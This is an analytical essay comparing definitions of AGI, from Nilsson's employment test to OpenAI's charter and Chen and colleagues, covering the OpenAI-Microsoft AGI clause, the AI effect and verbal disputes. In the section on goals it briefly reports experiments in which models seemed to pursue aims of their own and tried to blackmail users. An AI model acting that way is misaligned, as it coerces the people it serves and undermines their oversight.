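In his 2005 article *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!*, the Stanford AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test". To pass, AI programs would have to be able to do the jobs people ordinarily do. Researchers could track progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines did acceptably. Nilsson wrote about human-level AI, not AGI. He wanted general-purpose systems that people could teach, much as they train a new employee, rather than a separate program for each job.

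OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This requires systems to outperform people, not just match them, and to work largely on their own. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses a looser definition, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which doesn't mention work or autonomy.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models mostly drafted under human direction, adapts the charter's definition. Its version still refers to economically valuable work, but it includes performance at the human level as well as above it and doesn't require a system to pursue goals autonomously.

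Economic output also depends on things other than ability. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median forecast for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. On this view, automation takes longer because businesses also have to adopt the machines. Different phrasings of the same question moved the answers by 10 to 15 years, so wording may explain some of the 69-year gap, but most of it would remain.

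In Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI (2023), Morris and colleagues described a general system as one that handles a "wide range of non-physical tasks", including learning new skills. They did not require the system to have economic value. They rated autonomy on a separate scale, so a very capable system could still be one that people use only as a tool.

### The requirements compared

The table is based on the wording of each definition and its authors' explanations of it. The last column gives Chen and colleagues' definition for comparison.

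| Requirement | Gubrud, 1997 | Nilsson, 2005 | Goertzel and Pennachin, 2007 | Legg and Hutter, 2007 | OpenAI charter, 2018 | Morris and colleagues, 2023 | Chen and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Human bar | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes, to be exceeded | Yes, at several levels | Yes |
| Learning new tasks | New knowledge only | Yes | Yes | Implied | Not stated | Yes | Not separately |
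| Autonomy | Not stated | Not stated | Yes | Pursues goals it is given | Yes | Rated separately | No |
| Self-understanding | No | No | Yes | No | No | In part | No |
| Economic output | Usefulness at work | Share of jobs | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Body | No | For some jobs | No | No | Not stated | No | No |
| Consciousness | Expressly not | No | No | Only if it affects performance | No | Expressly not | No |

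Breadth is the only requirement that all seven definitions share. A standard based on human ability is common, but both 2007 definitions lack one, including the definition in the book that gave the field its name.

None of the definitions requires consciousness. Legg and Hutter care about consciousness, emotions and free will only to the extent that they measurably affect what an agent can do. Goertzel and Pennachin's "self-understanding" comes closest to requiring it, but a system could have self-understanding in the practical sense of knowing what it can and can't do. Burnell and colleagues include this self-knowledge in their list as metacognition.

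Goertzel and Pennachin already required learning and autonomy in 2007. Definitions based on work are even older, but the measure has changed. Gubrud and Nilsson asked which jobs a machine could do, while OpenAI's charter uses the economic value of the work.

### Did Chen and colleagues redefine AGI?

According to Quattrociocchi and colleagues, AGI originally meant robustness across environments, reliable generalisation to new situations and autonomous, goal-directed behaviour. They say this meaning stayed broadly stable for many years, until some writers began to define AGI by benchmark results or economic output instead.

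Critics who deny that current AI systems are AGI have a good case under Goertzel and Pennachin's definition. Chen and colleagues don't require autonomy or self-understanding, so a system could meet their definition even if people always had to set its tasks and check its work. That system might not have enough "autonomous self-control" to meet Goertzel and Pennachin's earlier definition.

Legg and Hutter's definition rewards generalisation, because an agent has to do well in many environments to get a high score. But the score is a weighted sum with no minimum for any environment, so an agent can make up for complete failure in one by doing well in others. A high score therefore gives little assurance of reliability. The agent also doesn't choose its own goals, because the rewards determine them.

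Legg and Hutter also reject the idea that intelligence depends on the process behind the behaviour. In reply to Block's table of stored conversations, they write that they "simply do not care" whether an agent works by a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table, as long as it succeeds in a huge range of environments. They give a similar answer to Searle's Chinese room. This makes them an awkward authority to cite on AGI when arguing that similar behaviour gives no insight into the underlying process.

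Defining intelligence by test results is not new either. In 2003, Selmer Bringsjord and Bettina Schimanski proposed that an agent is intelligent if and only if it excels at every validated test of human intelligence. Legg and Hutter objected that a computer might pass by combining special-purpose programs for number sequences, analogies and shapes, and be nearly useless at anything else. Quattrociocchi and colleagues' distrust of benchmarks therefore has a long history too.

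In one respect, Chen and colleagues set a much higher requirement than the 2007 book did, because they ask for "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do" rather than a variety of complex problems. They kept the older idea of human-level performance but dropped the requirement that the system direct itself. That can fairly be called a departure from Goertzel and Pennachin, though there was no single original definition of AGI.

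### Has the bar gone up?

People who think AGI already exists often complain that the standard keeps rising, as it did after machines won at chess. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many people who say "AGI" now mean superintelligence, or want to know whether the machine is conscious or has a soul.

The complaint is justified in some cases. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an essay on the Marine Corps University's website, treats AGI as another name for superintelligence. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than we are, would have read far less, and would learn and reason much better. No person could meet that standard, so failing it does not show whether a system meets a human-normed definition.

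Some of this drift has an innocent explanation, which is that people who expect AGI to lead quickly to superintelligence have little reason to keep the two terms apart. Gubrud thought in 1997 that merely reproducing human intelligence would probably mean surpassing it, because a machine doesn't get tired and its owners can copy it without educating each copy for 20 years. Goertzel and the other pioneers also expected AGI to lead to superintelligence.

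The complaint is not justified when critics ask for learning or autonomy, but it is harder to judge when they ask for memory that lasts for weeks. Goertzel and Pennachin required systems to learn to solve new problems, but their definition doesn't specify how long a system must remember the solution. On a loose reading, GPT-6 Astra met this requirement when it worked out the rules of unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3. Critics who also expect it to remember the rules a month later are reading the requirement more strictly, which seems reasonable because learning usually implies some retention.

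Creativity is another borderline case. Goertzel told Musser that Astra does nothing he couldn't do himself, though it works faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. None of the definitions in the table mentions creativity, but Legg and Hutter thought that creativity, suitably defined, would significantly affect how well an agent adapts to difficult environments. If they are right, testers should be able to detect a lack of creativity from an agent's results on new problems, without adding creativity to the definition.

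### AGI as a contract term

For several years, the meaning of AGI also had legal and financial consequences. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". Under the agreement between the companies, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces how the terms changed:

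| Date | What the companies agreed or announced |
|---|---|
| 2023 | AGI arrives when OpenAI has systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion, according to a later press report |
| October 2025 | An independent expert panel has to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI |
| February 2026 | The definition and the process remain the same |
| April 2026 | Fixed dates apply, whatever progress OpenAI's technology makes |

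The $100 billion test has almost nothing to do with general intelligence. A company could make that much from a narrow system that designed very good drugs, while a system that could do everything a person can might earn far less if competitors sold similar ones cheaply. But the test did give the two companies something they could measure, whereas the charter's definition would have been hard to apply in a dispute. OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI early and Microsoft from denying it, and the panel would have taken the final decision away from both.

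The April agreement removed the need for a decision. Microsoft (2026) announced that its licence to OpenAI's models and products would continue through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and the analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) both inferred from that phrase that the AGI clause no longer applied.

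OpenAI has also given the term less prominence elsewhere. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) contrasts the 2018 charter with new principles by chief executive Sam Altman, which focus more on AI's present effects and on who holds power over it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, avoids the word "AGI" and prefers "powerful AI", according to Huxiu.

When Brockman welcomed reporters to the "AGI era" in September, one of them asked whether this was a formal announcement. According to Huxiu, he answered that AGI was no longer tied to the agreement with Microsoft and had become more of a concept about the company's mission and spirit. About a week earlier, Altman had said that OpenAI was not quite at AGI but would have an internal system he was willing to call AGI by the end of 2026. At about the same time, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said the company was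 80 per cent of the way there. Under the old contract, the expert panel might eventually have had to decide which of the three was right.

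## When an added requirement changes the definition and when it defeats the claim

For much of the twentieth century, many people thought a machine would need general intelligence to play chess well. They changed their minds soon after Deep Blue beat the world champion. *Intelligence is whatever machines cannot (yet) do*, a 2024 blog post, reports that they then said chess is only a game, is finite, and has clear rules, unlike real life. When IBM's Watson later beat the best players of *Jeopardy!*, a television quiz, sceptics called it a parlour trick. Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote a remark attributed to John McCarthy, a founder of the field: "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore." Researchers call this pattern the AI effect.

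People may have changed the requirement after Deep Blue won at chess because they didn't like the result, but they may also have learned that chess was a poor test. They had reasoned that because people need foresight, memory and concentration to play well, a machine would need them too. Deep Blue played well by examining about 200 million positions a second, and it could do nothing else. Skill at chess is still some evidence that a person can think ahead in other matters, but it is almost no evidence of this in a program built for chess.

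Which explanation is right depends on what the person claimed beforehand. Someone who defined intelligence as the ability to win at chess, then withdrew the definition when a machine won, changed the standard. Someone who instead predicted that only a generally intelligent machine could win was wrong about chess, and was right to stop using it as a test. They could still deny that Deep Blue had general intelligence without changing their definition, because it never had competence across many kinds of mental task.

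### Tests and requirements

Chess was an evidential test, a task on which success is a fallible sign of general intelligence. A constitutive requirement is part of what general intelligence is, so a system that doesn't meet it doesn't have general intelligence, whatever else it can do. Similarly, fever is a sign of influenza, but having influenza means having the virus. A doctor who finds no virus in a feverish patient can withdraw the diagnosis without changing the definition of influenza.

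Arguments about AI often fail to distinguish requirements that change the definition of general intelligence from requirements that defeat the claim that AI meets it. *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do* recounts that in January 2020, Marcus published a set of easy problems that OpenAI's GPT-2 got wrong, and concluded that it was time to consider investing in different approaches. Two years later, GPT-3 could solve most of them. Marcus then listed 15 new problems that GPT-3 couldn't solve, and about a year later, GPT-4 could solve most of those too.

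This is a poor record of prediction, but it doesn't show that Marcus changed his standard for AGI. In *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, Marcus says the ability to cope with new things is what would make AGI general. The problems on his lists were evidence about that ability, and a model can solve last year's problems and still fail at new ones. But each time models solve the problems on one list, the next list becomes weaker evidence of a permanent limit. A critic can avoid this by naming in advance the results that would change their mind, as Marcus did in his bet with Brundage.

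### Four questions to ask of a requirement

When someone says that a system isn't generally intelligent because it lacks some feature, four questions help to sort out what kind of objection it is:

1. Was the requirement in the stated definition, or implied by it?
2. Do the people who set the bar meet it?
3. Does lacking it predict failure at the listed tasks?
4. Do we apply it equally to people and machines?

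Suppose a company says that its robot is a good cook, meaning that it can make a wide range of meals as well as an ordinary home cook. Critics raise five objections:

| Objection | What the questions bring out | Kind of objection |
|---|---|---|
| It burns most of what it fries | The definition covers fried food, and home cooks can fry | Refutation |
| It can't follow a recipe it hasn't seen before | The definition doesn't mention new recipes, but "a wide range" implies them, and home cooks can follow them | Clarification |
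| It has no sense of smell | The definition doesn't mention smell, but a cook without it may season food badly | Prediction, which a taster can check |
| It doesn't enjoy cooking | The definition doesn't mention enjoyment, and the meals are just as good without it | New definition |
| It has never won a Michelin star | Hardly any home cook has won one | New definition |

A clarification can also defeat the claim. Once both sides accept that a good cook can follow a new recipe, a robot that can't follow one isn't a good cook. The robot's missing sense of smell doesn't defeat the claim unless it leads to poor cooking, such as badly seasoned meals.

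The fourth question tests whether people forgive their host for salty soup but count it against the robot. People can still check one cook more often than the other, because asking for more evidence isn't the same as setting a higher standard.

A definition can also include a requirement that most people don't meet, such as full marks on Hendrycks and colleagues' battery. A system that misses it fails that definition but may still be as capable as an ordinary person.

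### Lowering the bar

People can also change a definition by removing a requirement. If the robot burns dinner and the company replies that a good cook only has to make salads, the company has changed the definition as much as the critic who demands a Michelin star.

Marcus accuses others of doing this with AGI. He had proposed that AGI should be "flexible and general, with resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence". He contrasts this with a weaker standard, beating most untrained people most of the time. He recalls that his definition caused no controversy when he offered it and asked Shane Legg about it.

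Marcus is right that anyone who accepted the reliability requirement and then dropped it when systems proved unreliable would be lowering the standard. But his definition doesn't bind people who never accepted it. Chen and colleagues leave out autonomy, which some older definitions required, but they do so openly and argue for the choice. Jensen Huang's remark that AGI had already arrived "for certain tasks" is a much clearer case of lowering the standard, because it removes generality, the one requirement all the older definitions shared.

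### Consciousness

In his 1950 paper, Turing considered the demand that a thinking machine be conscious. The year before, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had said that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing replied that, taken strictly, this meant that the only way to be sure a machine thinks is to be the machine. By the same standard, nobody could be sure that other people think. In practice, people avoid this argument by politely assuming that everyone thinks.

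He then imagined examining the machine on its sonnet, as a teacher might examine a pupil. The examiner asks why the first line compares someone to a summer's day and not a spring day, and the machine replies that "a spring day" wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests a winter's day, which does scan, and the machine replies that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. Turing thought that after enough answers like these, Jefferson would stop calling the machine a mere contrivance. He accepted that consciousness is mysterious, but didn't think anyone had to solve the mystery before deciding whether a machine could do well in his game.

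Some people think consciousness matters because understanding requires experience. On this view, a person who understands the word "pain" knows what pain feels like, and a system that feels nothing can use the word but not understand it. Definitions that list reading comprehension don't already include this requirement, because testers who use them mark a reader's answers and don't try to find out what the reader experiences. Someone who wants comprehension to include experience is making a serious proposal for a different definition.

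The view also suggests that a system without experience will misjudge things people know from experience, such as how grief affects a colleague's work. A tester can test this by asking people and the system the same questions about grief. If the system does worse, its poor answers count against it under the existing definition.

Pothos and Widdows (2025) make a causal claim of this kind in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*. They argue that the greatest human achievements, such as symphonies and complex scientific theories, depended on language together with invention, complex inference, a body and self-awareness, and they think chatbots lack only the last two. They may be right about symphonies, but most people have never written one, so the argument is of little use in judging whether a machine matches an ordinary adult. Pothos and Widdows also deny that human intelligence differs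 in kind from that of many animals, which they think have everything on the list except complex language.

Treating intelligence and consciousness as separate questions also helps people who are sure that machines aren't conscious, because *Don't dethrone consciousness* points out that they can reject AI consciousness without dismissing what AI can do. Conversely, an article in Scientific American argues that building an AGI would tell us little about whether it had subjective experience.

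### A body

Chen and colleagues think people require a body for intelligence only when judging AI, and they call this anthropocentric bias. They say we would credit intelligence to an alien we knew only by radio, or to a brain kept alive in a vat. They also cite Stephen Hawking, whose physical limitations did not reduce his intelligence.

Will Conner, commenting at Daily Nous, gives three reasons for doubting Chen and colleagues' argument that general intelligence doesn't require a body. No serious expert he knows of says intelligence requires a *human* body, and many call some molluscs intelligent. The alien and the brain in the vat may show that something without a body can be intelligent, but Chen and colleagues need to show that it can be *generally* intelligent. And Hawking had a body, and used technology to act in the world on his own initiative.

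Hawking could move normally until he was a young man, so he had learned how objects behave long before he lost his speech. His case shows that someone can go on thinking brilliantly with very little movement, but not that he could have acquired the same abilities without ever having moved.

Conner thinks the better argument for a body is that general intelligence requires a system to receive feedback from its environment and adapt to it. Many AI systems now do this without a body. A coding agent, for example, runs a program, reads the error message and tries something else. Some philosophers also require continuous contact, through a body in a particular place, with a lasting world that other creatures share. They think we get our most basic concepts from such contact.

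People may learn some concepts through having a body, but there may be other ways to learn them. The idea does suggest where AI systems might fail. For example, someone who has carried furniture can often see that a sofa won't go round the bend in a staircase. A tester could show people and machines photographs of sofas and staircases and compare their answers. If the machines did as well as people, insisting on a body would add a new requirement to the definition.

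Burnell and colleagues include a physical skill, motor control, in their detailed taxonomy, so a system that can't control movement has a gap by their standard. Applied strictly, this requirement would also exclude a paralysed person, which is a good reason not to make it a condition of general intelligence.

### Goals of its own

Chen and colleagues accept that current language models don't form independent goals or act unprompted, and that even coding agents typically wait for a user to start them. But they argue that autonomy, though it matters for moral responsibility, isn't part of intelligence. They compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, which they imagine as a system that gives accurate answers but only when asked, and say the Oracle would still be intelligent.

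Conner objects that this answers the wrong claim. The critics he has in mind say that autonomy is necessary for general intelligence, not that it is part of what general intelligence is. Oxygen, for instance, is necessary for human thought but isn't part of thinking. He finds it plausible that a generally intelligent system has to transfer knowledge between domains, form new goals in new situations, and adapt as it pursues them.

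"Forming goals" could mean choosing what to care about, or it could mean working out what needs doing when nobody has spelled it out. A definition based on mental tasks doesn't require the first, and many capable employees spend their working lives on goals that somebody else set. As an example of the second, suppose a family asks someone to keep an elderly man company for the afternoon, and the man leaves the gas on. Any competent adult would turn it off, but the Oracle of Delphi would say nothing unless somebody asked it about the gas.

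Chen and colleagues include practical reasoning in their definition, and noticing the gas is surely part of practical reasoning. Requiring this second kind of goal-setting therefore clarifies the definition, and a system that often failed at such goal-setting would not meet it. The Oracle example is a good reply only to people who require the first kind.

It is also unclear how far current systems lack goals. Another commenter at Daily Nous mentions experiments in which models seemed to pursue aims of their own, and even tried to blackmail their users. A third replies that these chatbots only produce text resembling what people write, and never stop behaving as chatbots. This reply is weaker for agents that can act on what they write by running programs and sending messages. But an agent that pursues an aim nobody gave it may still be bad at noticing the gas.

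### A humanlike process

Maudlin and Vannacci treat the way a system works as evidence, so they can accept the same definition of intelligence as everyone else and disagree only about whether a model meets it. Feser wants to change the definition. In Catholic World Report's *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, he argues that a definition should state a thing's essence and leave out whatever follows from it. Water is clear, and liquid at room temperature, but its chemical composition, H₂O, makes it water. Feser thinks skill at mathematics, language and science similarly follows from intelligence without being intelligence. Brain damage, for example, can prevent an intelligent person from showing these skills.

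Feser defines intelligence as the ability to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason logically from one proposition to another. Under this definition, success at any task on Chen and colleagues' list is only evidence of intelligence. He thinks machines lack this ability because they respond only to the physical form of symbols, not their meaning. He also thinks this is why people can make them fail by using unusual wording.

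But he says that even if more data or a better algorithm removed those failures, the result would only be a more convincing simulation. He compares AI to the stage magicians Penn and Teller, who can't produce real magic however good their tricks become, because their methods are ordinary.

The comparison works for magic because "real magic" means something that ordinary methods can't produce, but whether ordinary computation can produce intelligence is the point in dispute. Some things also can't be simulated without being done. A machine's "simulated" proof, for example, is a proof if it contains no errors. A commenter on the article in Catholic World Report similarly complains that Feser offers no way to tell real intelligence from a very good simulation, and adds that people can be tripped up too.

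Feser could fairly reply that he hasn't changed the definition, since his account of intelligence is centuries older than the term AGI. But Chen and colleagues claim that the models meet a different definition, so his objection is that they have defined the wrong thing.

Tech Policy Press' *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* gives a more practical reason for looking past behaviour. It argues that using the same tests to build a system and to evaluate it is circular. This is a good objection to the tests, but testers can meet it without requiring a humanlike process. They can test machines on new questions, as teachers do with pupils who have prepared using old exam papers.

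### Learning that lasts

*Intelligence is whatever machines cannot (yet) do*, a 2024 post on the AI effect, revisits a 2021 magazine article that listed four things AI couldn't do: use common sense, learn continuously, understand cause and effect, and reason ethically. By 2024, according to the post, GPT-4 got the common-sense problems mostly right. It was bad at causal inference, but so are most people, and it was probably good enough to answer the article's complaint. Whether it could reason ethically depended on whose ethics were the standard. On continuous learning, it could adapt during a conversation but kept nothing afterwards without further training, and the post calls long-term memory perhaps the biggest technical challenge.

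This requirement was already on the 2021 list, so critics didn't invent it after models had met all the others. Hendrycks et al. and Burnell et al. both include it in their definitions. Chen et al. don't list it separately, but their definition starts from the ability to do almost all the mental tasks that a person can do. Remembering on Friday what a colleague explained on Monday is one of those tasks, and nearly every adult can do it, so the requirement clarifies their definition. Whether it also defeats their claim depends on how well a system's notes can substitute for memory, which researchers have hardly tested over weeks.

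Chen and colleagues answer a different objection about learning, that children learn a concept from a few examples while models need enormous amounts of data. They reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays just as well as one who took a year. This is a good answer about speed, but it assumes that both masters retain what they learned, so it doesn't apply to a system that retains nothing.

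Elisa Freschi, at Daily Nous, doubts that this is a good answer even about speed. She thinks the gap between the amounts of data an infant and a model use is so large that the two must be doing different things, with the baby recognising a pattern and the model relying on quantity. Another commenter, David Duffy, asks whether a difference in the amount of data shows that the processes have nothing in common. If Freschi is right, models should do badly when examples are scarce. GPT-6 Astra's results on games without instructions are evidence against that prediction, at least for simple games.

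### Revolutionary discovery

Some people say they will believe in AGI when a machine makes a discovery like relativity. Chen and colleagues answer that hardly any person has done this. According to Johnson, Chen and colleagues think AI industry leaders tend to set such standards because they are thinking about profit, and that demands for perfect reliability and instant learning have the same source.

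Quattrociocchi and colleagues discount the discoveries that models have helped to make, though they don't demand a discovery. They cite the mathematician Terence Tao's view that AI solutions to Erdős problems mostly reflect fast searching and recombining of existing techniques. They add that some of these problems had stayed open because few people had looked at them, not because they were especially hard. Both points are reasons not to be too impressed, but they don't show that the models do worse than ordinary people, who can't solve Erdős problems by any method.

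A stronger version of the demand would take account of how much text the models were trained on. We might expect a person who remembered that much of the scientific literature to notice connections that specialists had missed. If a model rarely found such connections, that would be some evidence that it reasons less well than its knowledge suggests. But no such person exists, so nobody knows how many connections to expect.

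A great discovery wouldn't establish general intelligence either, because a narrow system can make one, just as a narrow system can play chess well. AlphaFold can't do anything except predict protein shapes, and two of its developers won a share of a Nobel prize for those predictions.

### Banning the disputed word

Some of these disagreements may be only about words. In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers explains how to tell. His first example, from William James, is a man who walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the trunk stays between them. Whether the man goes round the squirrel depends on what "go round" means. He does if it means passing to the north, east, south and west of the squirrel, but not if it means being in front of it, then to its right, behind it and to its left. Once people who disagree about the answer see this difference,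 they have nothing left to argue about.

Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly because the two sides disagree about what a word means. To test for this, he bans the word and asks whether they still disagree about some part of the original dispute. Two people arguing about free will, for example, might stop using the term and still disagree about whether anyone is morally responsible for an action that earlier causes determined. Then the dispute was about more than a word, unless they also mean different things by "responsible", in which case they can ban that word too.

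Chen and colleagues say that current systems are AGI, and Marcus and his co-authors say they aren't. The table shows where each side seems to stand on some claims that don't use the words "AGI", "intelligence" or "human-level".

| Claim | Chen and colleagues | Marcus and his co-authors |
|---|---|---|
| The models get very good results on many hard tests | Yes | Yes |
| They depend on people to set their goals | Yes | Yes |
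| They sometimes make confident mistakes | Yes | Yes |
| They handle unfamiliar problems about as well as people do | Yes | No |
| Their behaviour is good evidence of what goes on inside them | Yes | No |

The argument about goals is about terminology. Both sides agree on what the models do, and disagree only about whether a system that needs people to set its goals should be called generally intelligent. *Turing cycles* concludes that the models have human-level intelligence in one sense but not in another, which fairly describes this part of the dispute.

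It doesn't cover the last two claims. Whether the models can handle unfamiliar problems is a factual question, and testers could answer much of it by giving models and people the same new problems. The two sides would first have to agree on which people and which problems to use, or they would soon disagree about what "unfamiliar" means. The last claim is about what counts as evidence, so Chen and colleagues could be right about unfamiliar problems and still not persuade Quattrociocchi and colleagues on this claim.

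The method can fail. Vermeulen argues in *Verbal Disputes and the Varieties of Verbalness* (2018) that accounts like Chalmers's, which focus on the meaning of the disputed sentence, miss some merely verbal disputes in philosophy.

A verbal dispute can also be worth having. Chalmers cites contracts, where money depends on a word, and "torture", where the word affects what people will tolerate. The meaning of "AGI" mattered contractually while it determined Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology. It may still affect what people will tolerate, since Quattrociocchi and colleagues worry that people who overestimate these systems will give them too much trust and authority.

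López de Sa (2017), in *Featured Philosopher*, discusses metalinguistic negotiation, in which someone uses a word to argue for what it should mean. A person who says "that isn't AGI" about a system that invents legal cases may know exactly what the system can do. They may mean that nobody should use such an impressive name for something so unreliable. People can reasonably argue about that, but more test results won't settle it.

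### When to change a definition

In *Proofs and Refutations* (1963), the philosopher Imre Lakatos shows how people can use definitions to avoid admitting that they were wrong. He imagines a class discussing polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces, such as cubes. The class has a theorem that V − E + F = 2, where V is the number of corners, E the number of edges and F the number of faces. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. Two pupils, Alpha and Gamma, keep finding exceptions, and a third, Delta, keeps changing the definition to exclude them:

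| Definition of a polyhedron | Exception | V − E + F |
|---|---|---|
| A solid whose surface consists of polygons | A cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it | 16 − 24 + 12 = 4 |
| A surface made of polygons | Two triangular pyramids joined along one edge | 6 − 11 + 8 = 3 |
| The same, but with exactly two polygons meeting at each edge, and no parts joined only at a corner | A spiky solid with twelve star-shaped faces | 12 − 30 + 12 = −6 |

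Lakatos calls this "monster-barring", because Delta dismisses each exception as a monster rather than a real polyhedron. Alpha complains that Delta is inventing definitions "as barricades against the falsification" of his pet ideas, and sarcastically suggests defining a polyhedron as anything for which the formula gives 2. No counterexample could then refute the theorem, and there would be nothing left to investigate.

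Defining intelligence as whatever machines can't yet do has the same effect. It makes "no machine is intelligent" true by definition, so we learn nothing about machines from that claim. Defining general intelligence as whatever the leading language models can do would be the opposite mistake.

But people are sometimes justified in changing a definition because of an awkward case. *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist* (2009) points out that the shapes that satisfy the formula share an important property. If they were made of rubber, one could inflate them into a sphere. One couldn't do this with a picture frame, because it has a hole through it, and the formula gives 0 for that shape. Mathematicians had been looking for a fact about all polyhedra and found a useful distinction between two kinds. *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist* argues that we should celebrate such a change when people have good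 reasons for it.

Philosophers call the deliberate improvement of concepts "conceptual engineering". Chalmers mentions a case from *Moby-Dick*, whose narrator insists that the whale is a fish, although he knows that Linnaeus separated whales from fish because they have lungs and warm blood. The narrator and Linnaeus needn't disagree about any fact. But the biologists' classification is more useful, because someone who learns that whales are mammals can infer that they feed their young on milk.

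A new requirement for general intelligence can be useful if it helps us predict what a system can do. Adding lasting memory to a definition that had left it out would improve the definition, because a system that retains what it is taught can probably manage many jobs that last for weeks. Adding a requirement for living cells would only exclude machines, since knowing that a system runs on living cells would tell us much less about what it can do.

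If a system meets one definition of general intelligence and researchers then write a better one, they should still report that it met the first, along with whether it meets the second. When astronomers decided in 2006 that Pluto wasn't a planet, they didn't reject earlier findings about its orbit. ARC Prize did something similar when it began publishing scores from its standard harness alongside scores from developers' adapters.

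The order of comparison also matters. The teacher in Lakatos's class proposes that the pupils first compare the rival definitions, and only then look at how the results differ. For AI, that means choosing the requirements before the next model's scores come out, when neither its makers nor their critics know which definition will suit them.
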